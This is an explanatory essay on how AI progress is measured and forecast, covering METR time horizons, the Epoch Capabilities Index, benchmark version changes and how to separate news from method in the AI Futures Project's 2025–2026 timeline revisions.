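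AI did less well on the tasks that relied heavily on judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, the staff found none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can check, but this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Naam sees a similar gap in OpenAI's internal data, where the length of real tasks that the company's AI could do at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest.

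If METR assigned such tasks a length in hours and counted them as failures in the curve, the horizons of current models would fall even though their abilities had not changed. A later model that learned to design useful evaluations would then seem to leap ahead, even if its gain on a suite of checkable tasks might be ordinary.

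## Capability indices: one score from many benchmarks

METR can put all its tasks on one scale because each has a length in minutes. Most benchmarks have no common unit like this, and a score of 60% on one may require far more ability than 60% on another. Building a capability index therefore requires estimating each benchmark's difficulty from the scores themselves.

### How Epoch builds its index

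Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They started with 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They apply the S-shaped curve of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, so each model has one ability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. They then find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores, without using the models' release dates or the amount of computing used to train them.

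A benchmark's slope determines how many index points a gain in score is worth. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

No model needs to have taken every benchmark. In this invented example, all three benchmarks have a slope of 0.1:

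| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 27% | – |
| Model Y | – | 73% | 27% |
| Model Z | – | – | 73% |

With that slope, a score of 73% puts a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 27% puts it 10 points below. Model X's results imply that B is 20 points harder than A, and model Y's imply that C is 20 points harder than B. Model Z's estimated capability is therefore 40 points above model X's, although the two have no benchmark in common.

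The scale also needs a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. For the public index, Epoch rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. One unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points.

Epoch has since changed both the inputs and the calculation. Epoch AI's *Overview* listed 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and by September its *Included benchmarks* listed 59, with scores for 264 models. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which finds one best value for each model's ability. The current Bayesian method produces a range of plausible values, and Epoch publishes their mean with a 90% interval. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling provide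 little information about ability.

### Why published scores move

Because Epoch estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together, a new result for one model can change another model's score. Suppose model Y in the example had trained on questions like those in benchmark C and scored 50% on it instead of 27%. Benchmark C's estimated difficulty would then fall by 10 points, and so would model Z's score, without anyone retesting model Z. In the real index, many other results constrain each benchmark's estimated difficulty, so the shifts are much smaller.

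They can still change the order of models. The table converts scores from the paper into index points, using the two fixed models, and compares them with a table that Epoch published with data up to December 2025:

| Model | Score in the paper | In index points | Epoch's later table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.1 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.3 |
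| o3-mini | 2.29 | 141.4 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

Claude Opus 4 rose by 2.4 points and went from last to first among the three models in the middle. Its 90% interval in the later table runs from 139.8 to 145.1, so a revision of that size is unremarkable. But some leads that make the news are smaller. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point.

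Fixing the scores of two models can also change the scores of the others. If new results put GPT-5 at 151, Epoch has to shrink the scale by about 5% to bring it back to 150. A model at 140 then loses half a point and a model at 170 loses almost two, because the change is proportional to a model's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The measured growth rate also falls by about 5%, from 15 points a year to 14.3.

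Even the definition of a model used to fix the scale can change. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch said that GPT-5 scored 150 at medium effort, a setting for how long the model works on an answer. In the later table, GPT-5 has that score at high effort. If the high setting is more capable, 150 points now represent slightly more ability than they did at launch.

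### An average with version numbers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, averages test results in its Intelligence Index and gives each edition a version number. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on v4.1.1 and 53 on v4.3. The model was the same, so the 8-point difference is an artificial jump.

Replacing a single test can change a model's average score by several points. If a model averages 61 on ten equally weighted tests, and the evaluator replaces one on which it scored 95 with one on which it scores 15, the average falls to 53. The average isn't adjusted for how much harder the new test is. A rival that scores 57 on the new version is ahead of the model, but would appear to be behind if compared with the model's old score.

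Within one version, however, testing another model does not change any existing scores. Epoch's scores can be compared over a much longer period but may change whenever Epoch updates the data, so anyone quoting them needs to give the date of the edition.

### Seams inside a single benchmark

Scores on the same benchmark can come from different test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model.

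ARC-AGI-3 is not among the 59 benchmarks that Epoch listed in September. But on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, Astra's two scores taken alone would imply abilities 30 points apart, or about two years of progress at 15 points a year. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, since they all use the same software. The other score better shows what Astra can do with software that suits it. A chart that switches from one score to the other would show a jump caused by the change of harness.

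FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch found errors in 40% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, and issued a corrected version in June 2026. A model could score at most 60% on the old version, so one that solved half of the sound problems would have scored 30%. The same model should score about 50% on the corrected version if the repaired problems are as hard as the rest.

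Epoch removes this jump from its index by dividing old scores by the highest possible score, which turns 30% into 50%. It also treats the two versions as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty. If a model has scores on both, Epoch uses only the new one, so no model links the versions directly. Their estimated relative difficulty therefore depends on how the models tested on each version scored on other benchmarks.

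### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that had set a record, and estimated the date where the lines meet. Two lines beat a single line in 80% to 90% of 2,000 random resamples of the data, depending on the penalty for the extra line. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

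That is moderately good evidence that the index began to rise faster. Ho and colleagues are more cautious about detecting accelerations this way. In simulated data with no acceleration, their similar method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just under the threshold of 2 they had set for counting an acceleration.

To infer from a faster rise in the index that AI progress has accelerated, we must also assume that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability, that the links between old and new benchmarks are stable, and that the index samples the same kind of model throughout.

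Epoch AI defends the first premise in a limited form, saying that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, although other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. Critics reply that no scale of AI capability has meaningful intervals. Benchmark scores show which of two models is better, but the size of the gap between them comes from the index's assumed S-shaped curve.

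Suppose the record stands at 110, 118, 126, 141 and 156 in successive years. If we relabelled the scale so that every 15 points above 126 counted as 8, the record would rise by a steady 8 points a year. The relabelled scale would predict exactly the same benchmark scores if every benchmark's curve changed shape at 126 to match. So we cannot tell from the scores alone which version is right. Epoch gets its version by assuming that all benchmark curves have the same basic shape.

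One reply is that the shared curve fits reasonably well. Ho and colleagues found that it explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. This makes the index a convenient summary, but other curves might fit about as well.

The second reply is that smoothly relabelling a scale multiplies the growth rates just before and just after a given moment by the same number. If growth jumped from 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, it nearly doubled at that moment on any smooth relabelling of the scale. The relabelling above avoids this only because it has a sharp corner at 126. But the 17 records don't show whether there was a sudden jump. The interval for the jump's date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and Epoch did not compare its two lines with smooth exponential growth. If the speed-up was gradual, a smooth relabelling could turn the curve into a straight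 line.

The objection is therefore valid against the claim that AI capability in general is improving twice as fast. It does not affect the order of the models, the dates on which they passed each other, or the narrower claim that records rose nearly twice as fast on the index's own scale.

The second premise, stable links, is also doubtful, because the trend breaks close to a change in the available benchmarks. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out after 8 April 2024, the date of Epoch's break, and only one, GPQA Diamond, came out in the 17 months before it. If the calculation underestimates how sharply the new benchmarks separate models, it exaggerates the gaps between recent models. For example, a rise in benchmark score from 27% to 73% corresponds to 10 index points at a slope of 0.2 but 13 at a slope of 0.15.

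The new benchmarks may also have changed what the index measures. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. All the models that set records after October 2024 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the new benchmarks favour what these models do best, part of the acceleration comes from the choice of benchmarks. Refitting the index with only the benchmarks that predate the break would help show how large that part is, unless models were already scoring close to the maximum on them.

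The arrival of reasoning models is also a problem for the third premise, that the index samples the same kind of model throughout. Epoch uses each model's highest score across effort settings, and a reasoning model at a high setting can use much more computing per answer. The resulting gain in capability is real, but a switch to a new kind of model could produce a single burst of progress without a lasting change of pace. The early part of the trend is also poorly measured. GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133 points, whereas GPT-5.1's runs from 149 to 152.

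Growth since then suggests more than a single burst. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, Epoch puts growth since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the difference between them is not evidence of further acceleration.

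Epoch also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. This is evidence that the acceleration is real, but the two measures could share a flaw. METR's suite also joins short, simple tasks to longer ones that require many steps, and critics suspect that models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the same time. The two measures are also less independent now that Epoch includes METR's time horizons in the index.

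Scores for separate subjects cannot establish whether AI progress sped up in a subject such as mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them for long-term trends. Epoch takes the difficulty of each mathematics benchmark from the general index and recalculates only the models' abilities. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on those benchmarks as we would expect from a model with an overall score of 160. If all models improved faster in mathematics than elsewhere, the calculation could assign the mathematics benchmarks a lower difficulty, which would hide much of the difference.

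### From index points to hours

Index points are hard to interpret, so people convert them into time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted this relation, with the horizon in minutes:

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. That still allows large errors for single models. The table applies the formula to scores from the paper and compares the results with METR's figures from its original suite:

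| Model | Formula | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 8 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| o1 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 108 minutes | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The formula's estimates are too low for all three Claude models and too high for all three OpenAI models. Ho and colleagues found that recent Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicts, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. METR also tested the OpenAI models at medium effort, whereas the scores in the paper are for high effort. The formula can therefore be consistently too high or too low for one company's models, so a conversion for that company's next model should take the errors for its earlier models into account.

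Extending the line beyond the models that have both measures increases the errors. When Epoch launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a model 20 points above the last measured one would have a horizon 16 times as long. At 4 points per doubling, its horizon would be 32 times as long, and at 6 points, about 10 times. All three rates might fit the measured models acceptably.

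Units can add to the confusion. Ho and colleagues extrapolate the index to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028 and convert this into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The 17 weeks therefore make sense only as 168-hour weeks. But METR's measure is based on how long people work on a task, so many readers will think of working weeks.

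Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the strongest models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but METR's suite at the time could not test results above 16 hours. Naam explains in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Todd started from Anthropic's own capability index, which adds another conversion with its own error. The result reported from the November update was a working week, which suggests that Todd's conversion was roughly right as a prediction of METR's measure, although the new suite contains different tasks.

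### Internal data from OpenAI and Google

Naam compares such conversions with company data, in which AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. Estimates converted from the Epoch index are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

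Those ratios imply converted horizons of about six and nine hours at 80% success, so they do not come from Todd's 30 to 40 hours. Dividing Todd's figure by OpenAI's 16 minutes would give a gap of 110 to 150 times, but the two horizons may be at different success rates.

Much of the gap could arise because METR counts hours differently from OpenAI and Google. METR's task lengths reflect a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates reflect experts who are ten times faster, a 33-fold or 41-fold gap shrinks to about 3-fold or 4-fold. The rest may come from the messiness of real work, which Naam emphasises.

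The definition of success also matters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it had an "automated research intern" able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. But in October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. The two statements are compatible because the first describes what the system can do under human direction and the second describes how often agents finish tasks on their own.

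Growth rates make a better comparison than levels, since a constant difference in how people count hours cancels out. The slow growth that Naam sees in OpenAI's data depends heavily on his choice of an 80% success rate. Drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the results that OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours, at the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons:

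| Success rate | March | October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 18 months |

At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast as METR's trends would suggest, but at 80% they barely improved, because they gained more on long tasks than on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain, since they lie far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. Naam's argument for slow growth is therefore about reliable work, which a company may need before it stops checking the results.

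OpenAI warns that its staff may also have given agents different work as the agents improved. If staff handed over harder tasks of the same length, the success rates understate progress. A shift towards easier kinds of work would make progress look greater than it was. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If the work went from an equal mix of the two to 70% communication, overall success would rise from 56% to 61% with no improvement in either. OpenAI also changed its methodology between its September and November reports, so joining their figures would add another break in method to the series.

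We can show that a forecast was wrong only by comparing it with the quantity it predicted. In its original *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project expected that by now AI would be doing software tasks that take people months, on a scale like METR's. If METR's best current figure is about a working week, the scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred. We can't use OpenAI's 16-minute figure to refute a forecast of METR's time horizon, because it measures a different quantity.

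They do count against a forecast of automated research that treats METR's hours as hours of real work. Such a forecast needs to estimate the ratio of METR's hours to hours of real work, and how that ratio changes. If METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and OpenAI's internal horizon doubles every 5 months, the ratio nearly doubles in a year, and a forecast that holds it constant will predict automation too early.

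## Forecast revisions: news, method and definition

If a group of forecasters expects an AI milestone in 2032 in one edition and in 2031 in the next, the revision is −1 year. It can have four sources:

- News is new information about the world, such as a model that does better than the group expected.
- A change of method is a different way of turning information into a forecast. It includes fixing a bug and thinking again about the same evidence.
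- A change of definition puts a different event in the forecast, such as AI doing all of a company's research instead of all of its programming.
- A change of summary statistic picks a different number from the same probability distribution, such as the most likely year instead of the median.

A better method can be a good reason to revise a forecast date, but it is not evidence that AI progress has sped up since the last edition. One commenter on the forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a post by the AI Futures Project, first said their views fell between those of two of the group's forecasters. After looking more closely at the numbers, the commenter moved to later dates and attributed this mostly to thinking more carefully.

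A revision compares two forecasts, whereas an error compares a forecast with the outcome. In March, Cotra decided that her January median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was much too low, ten months before anyone could know the error. METR's November chart reportedly shows the best models at about 40 hours, or a working week. If that is still the record in December and we ignore the change of tasks, her error will be about 16 hours. Her forecast would still not have failed, because she gave a 20% chance to figures above about 40 hours. A forecaster fails when outcomes fall outside the stated ranges much more often than the stated chances imply, or when something happens that the forecaster had given almost no chance.

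### Why good revisions are hard to predict

Someone who already knows that tomorrow's forecast will be lower should lower today's. For a probability or an average, this gives:

$$F_t = E[F_{t+1} \mid \text{information at } t]$$

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned the rule into a test that forecasts pass only if earlier revisions do not predict later ones. He found that real forecasts often failed it because a revision in one direction tended to be followed by more in the same direction. Those forecasters were taking in news too slowly. Someone with good evidence for moving from 30% to 50% should do so at once, not in four steps of five points. Forecasts also fail the test if switching models at a fixed lead time regularly lowers them.

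Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has published enough of his forecast history to check whether his revisions tended to go in the same direction. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision were equally likely to be earlier or later, regardless of the others, the last four would all match the first only one time in 16. Lifland recalls assuming in 2021 that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates, which may have made him slow to revise his forecast. His next two revisions were both later, to 2033 and 2035.

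The rule does not apply to medians, though, and forecasters of AI mostly publish medians. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, however long we have already waited. The average wait is then 10 years and the median about 6.6. If a year passes without the milestone, both dates move a year later. If it arrives, the average date turns out to have been nine years too late. These cancel out for the average:

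$$0.9 \times (+1) + 0.1 \times (-9) = 0$$

The median, by contrast, moves a year later nine times out of ten and 5.6 years earlier the tenth time, so on average it drifts about four months later per year. A forecaster who knew the exact odds would therefore keep moving the median later until the milestone arrived. In this example the delay is only one year per year, so it wouldn't explain a median that slips three years in one year.

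Predictability can also reveal whether a first estimate was any good. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise*, asked this about early estimates of US national output. If statisticians make the best use of their early data, later revisions reflect news and have no relation to the first estimate. But if the first estimate is the final figure plus measurement noise *e*, then:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\text{revision},\ \text{first estimate}) = -\operatorname{Var}(e)$$

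When revisions remove noise, unusually high first estimates tend to come down and unusually low ones to go up. Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that revisions to estimates of US output looked mostly like news. First estimates for record-setting AI models are more likely to contain noise that later work removes, because an error in a model's favor helps it set a record.

### How much a forecast should move

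A forecast can also move too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. For a forecaster who updates correctly:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1 - p_0) - p_T(1 - p_T)\right]$$

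A single step shows why. If a forecast of 50% goes to 80% or 20% with equal chances, the movement is 0.3², or 0.09, either way. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which is also 0.09. Here are two possible paths for an event that eventually happens:

| Path | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 70%, 60%, 90%, 100% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 80%, 30%, 80%, 100% | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The second forecaster's movement was two and a half times the average the rule allows. A single path is weak evidence, because the two sides only have to match across many forecasts. If movement is consistently too large over dozens of questions, the forecaster is probably overreacting to news or adding noise.

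Similarly, the expected squared change in the average date equals the expected fall in the variance. In the 10% example, the squared changes average 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9, and the variance falls from 90 to an average of 81. An AI Futures Project author put this informally in reply to a reader's question, writing that a year of data should reduce uncertainty on average. Uncertainty could still easily rise, the author added, if the milestone comes to look more distant, because the remaining probability then spreads over more years.

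### The asteroid that looked predictable

The forecasts for asteroid 2024 YR4 seem to break the rule that revisions should not be predictable. Astronomers found the asteroid in December 2024. NASA's probability that it would hit the Earth in 2032 rose from about 1% in late January 2025 to 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to 1.5%, 0.28% and 0.004% within a week. In hindsight, it can look as if the odds for a newly found asteroid always rise and then collapse.

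New observations narrow the region through which an asteroid might pass. As long as the Earth stays inside that region, it takes up a growing share of the space, and the estimated probability of impact rises. In a simplified case where each batch of observations halves the region, a probability of 1% becomes 2% if the Earth lies in the remaining half and 0 if it does not. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 1%.

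A miss was the likely outcome from the start, and the 1% forecast already reflected this by giving it a 99% chance. Forecasters could not have predicted the climb to 3.1%. If they update correctly, a probability that starts at 1% can reach 3.1% in at most about a third of cases, because otherwise the average forecast would rise above 1%. Such a climb is therefore fairly ordinary, and about 97% of the asteroids that reach 3.1% will still miss.

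NASA's forecast hardly moved by Augenblick and Rabin's measure. The squared changes between the figures above add up to 0.0009, while uncertainty fell by 0.0099. In the rare cases that end in an impact, movement greatly exceeds the fall in uncertainty, so the two balance out on average. The public saw the probability triple and then collapse, but it never moved by more than a few percentage points.

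### Splitting a revision into news and method

When forecasters change their data and their method together, they can separate the effects by running both methods on both sets of data. Take these invented medians:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 2032.0 | 2030.5 |
| New method | 2034.0 | 2031.0 |

The published forecast moves from 2032.0 to 2031.0. There are two routes between those cells, and they divide the year differently:

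| Order | News | Method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Method first | −3.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Average of the two | −2.25 | +1.25 | −1.0 |

The order matters because the new data have twice as much effect in the new method as in the old one. This could happen if, say, the data are about AI's help with research and the old method gave that help little weight. Either order is valid. Changing the data first shows how far the news would have moved the forecast date if the forecasters had kept their old method. Changing the method first shows how far the news moves the date under the new method, which is also what a restated series shows. Averaging the two results gives both orders equal weight but measures neither effect exactly.

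"News brought the date forward" could mean by 1.5 years or by 3, depending on the order in which the sources of revision are counted, so an author has to state that order. Three sources, with a change of definition as the third, have six possible orders, and all four have 24.

A total revision can be small even when its parts are large. Here the total is one year, although news contributed up to three years, and with slightly different numbers the two parts would have cancelled out completely.

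### From *AI 2027* to the press reports of January 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed for all four reasons. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that this timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and 2027 was only the team's most likely year.

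The scenario came with two versions of a model that forecast when a superhuman coder, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, would arrive. "Time horizon extension" continued METR's trend up to the length of task such a coder would need to manage. "Benchmarks and gaps" estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that METR also uses, and then added time for the differences between those tasks and real work. The versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for the chance that the model rested on confused reasoning or left something out.

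Over the next nine months both men's medians for AGI moved later:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
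| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |

Lifland's summer revision reflected both method (the corrections) and news (the slowed programmers), while his November revision mainly reflected method. Kokotajlo's earlier revision shows how hard it is to separate the two in one person's judgement. When he moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he said the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had convinced him, but probably only because events such as a slowdown in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) had already shaped his intuitions.

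In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, and newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its prediction. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The group replied in January that this and several other articles had compared the year it previously considered most likely with the new model's output at median parameters. It said the articles had also treated Lifland's parameters, the default on its website, as Kokotajlo's.

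The most likely year can be far from the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. In this invented forecast, 2027 is the most likely year and 2030 is the median:

| 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 43% |

A journalist who took 2027 from one edition and 2030 from the next would report a three-year delay in a forecast that had not changed.

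A model's output at median parameters can also differ from its median forecast. Suppose a milestone requires both enough computing power and a new idea, whose arrival dates are independent and each have a median of 2030. With both inputs at their medians, the model gives 2030. But there is only a 25% chance that both will have arrived by then, so the milestone's median date is later.

The newspapers correctly reported that the group's AGI forecasts had moved later. Since April, Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half, if a year given without a month is counted as the middle of that year, as the group does. *The Washington Post* compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median, which made his change look a year larger than it was. The group accepts some of the blame, since it had not prominently reported its old medians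 or its new most likely year. In November, it had added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was its most likely year at publication and that its members' medians were somewhat later. After the articles appeared, the group changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

Lifland's forecast differed even from the model's true median. His date for the automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his date for AGI was about a year and a half earlier because the model left out the automation of chip development and of the wider economy.

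### The updates of April and August 2026

In April the forecasts reversed direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. The group defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasting model used METR's time horizons as an input at that time, so a change in METR's task suite could shift the forecast and be mistaken for news about AI.

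The next edition was mostly about method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed two weaknesses in using time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will curve upwards. The authors therefore added two other ways to date the milestone, from AI companies' revenue and from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

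$$\text{months to go} = d \times \log_2\frac{u_{\text{AC}} - 1}{u_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction by the authors, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

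His overall median, from the fuller model, was also November 2027. Halstead's was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, with 10th and 90th percentiles of June 2027 and October 2070. The authors wrote that their dates had become only slightly earlier. They were somewhat encouraged that the three methods gave similar answers, but they had chosen the parameters for all three and acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views.

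The August edition also changed the definition. From then on, the forecasts assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which earlier editions had left unclear. This assumption rules out delays from regulation or a voluntary pause, so it can only make a forecast date earlier or leave it unchanged. Because the data, methods and definition changed together, the small overall revision doesn't show how much the new data alone changed the forecasts.

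### The update of November 2026

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason, so by their account the revision came mainly from news.

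METR estimated that the pace had doubled, only partly because of AI, and the authors convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. In August, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

The headline milestone also changed, from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher, which can hide the revision. A reader who compares Kokotajlo's August date for an Automated Coder, November 2027, with the new headline of 2027 will see almost no change. But in August he gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his date for that milestone moved earlier by a year or more. Lifland's moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to his comment reproduced in thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

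The authors combined several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Old model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the extra uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
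| Trend in staff's own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The first row applies the old method to new data, so it allows a rough split of the revision in which the data changes first. The new data moved the date nearly two years earlier, from the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's August date, to February 2027. The final forecast lies somewhere in 2027, so other methods and judgement moved the date later by up to ten months. This split is approximate because the filtered runs may not use Kokotajlo's parameters alone. Splitting the revision in the opposite order would require running the new methods on August's data.

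Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 treats METR's estimate as exact, although its range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3. Suppose the old model expected a speed-up of 1.2 due to AI, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and METR's estimate of 1.7 is about as uncertain as the model's forecast. Combining the two then gives a best estimate of about 1.4, which would justify a smaller revision. But a result that the model gave a less than 4% chance is also evidence that the model is wrong, and a wrong model deserves less weight. The authors looked for the mistake but could not reach strong conclusions.

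They also calculate that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August they had estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The two estimates are compatible because the August figure averages many measures, including revenue and computing power, while the November figure covers only the speed-up.

### Was the November revision predictable?

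If public evidence had already pointed to a speed-up, the forecasters should have revised their estimates sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He had made his own large revisions by then and only minor ones afterwards. He thinks many of the November revisions corrected earlier failures to update, the slowness that Nordhaus's test detects.

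But outsiders had reasons to discount what Anthropic published about itself. METR's researchers had seen internal data, so their confirmation is news even if the number is familiar. Outsiders can't easily judge how much news it is. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence on the grounds that it was proprietary and could help competitors.

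Others think the forecasters moved too far. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings but objects to how the project uses them. He argues that METR studied how AI speeds up AI research and has no evidence on the next step, from superhuman research to superhuman ability at everything. People who expect a long wait usually expect it at that step, for instance because they think data from other fields will be slow to collect.

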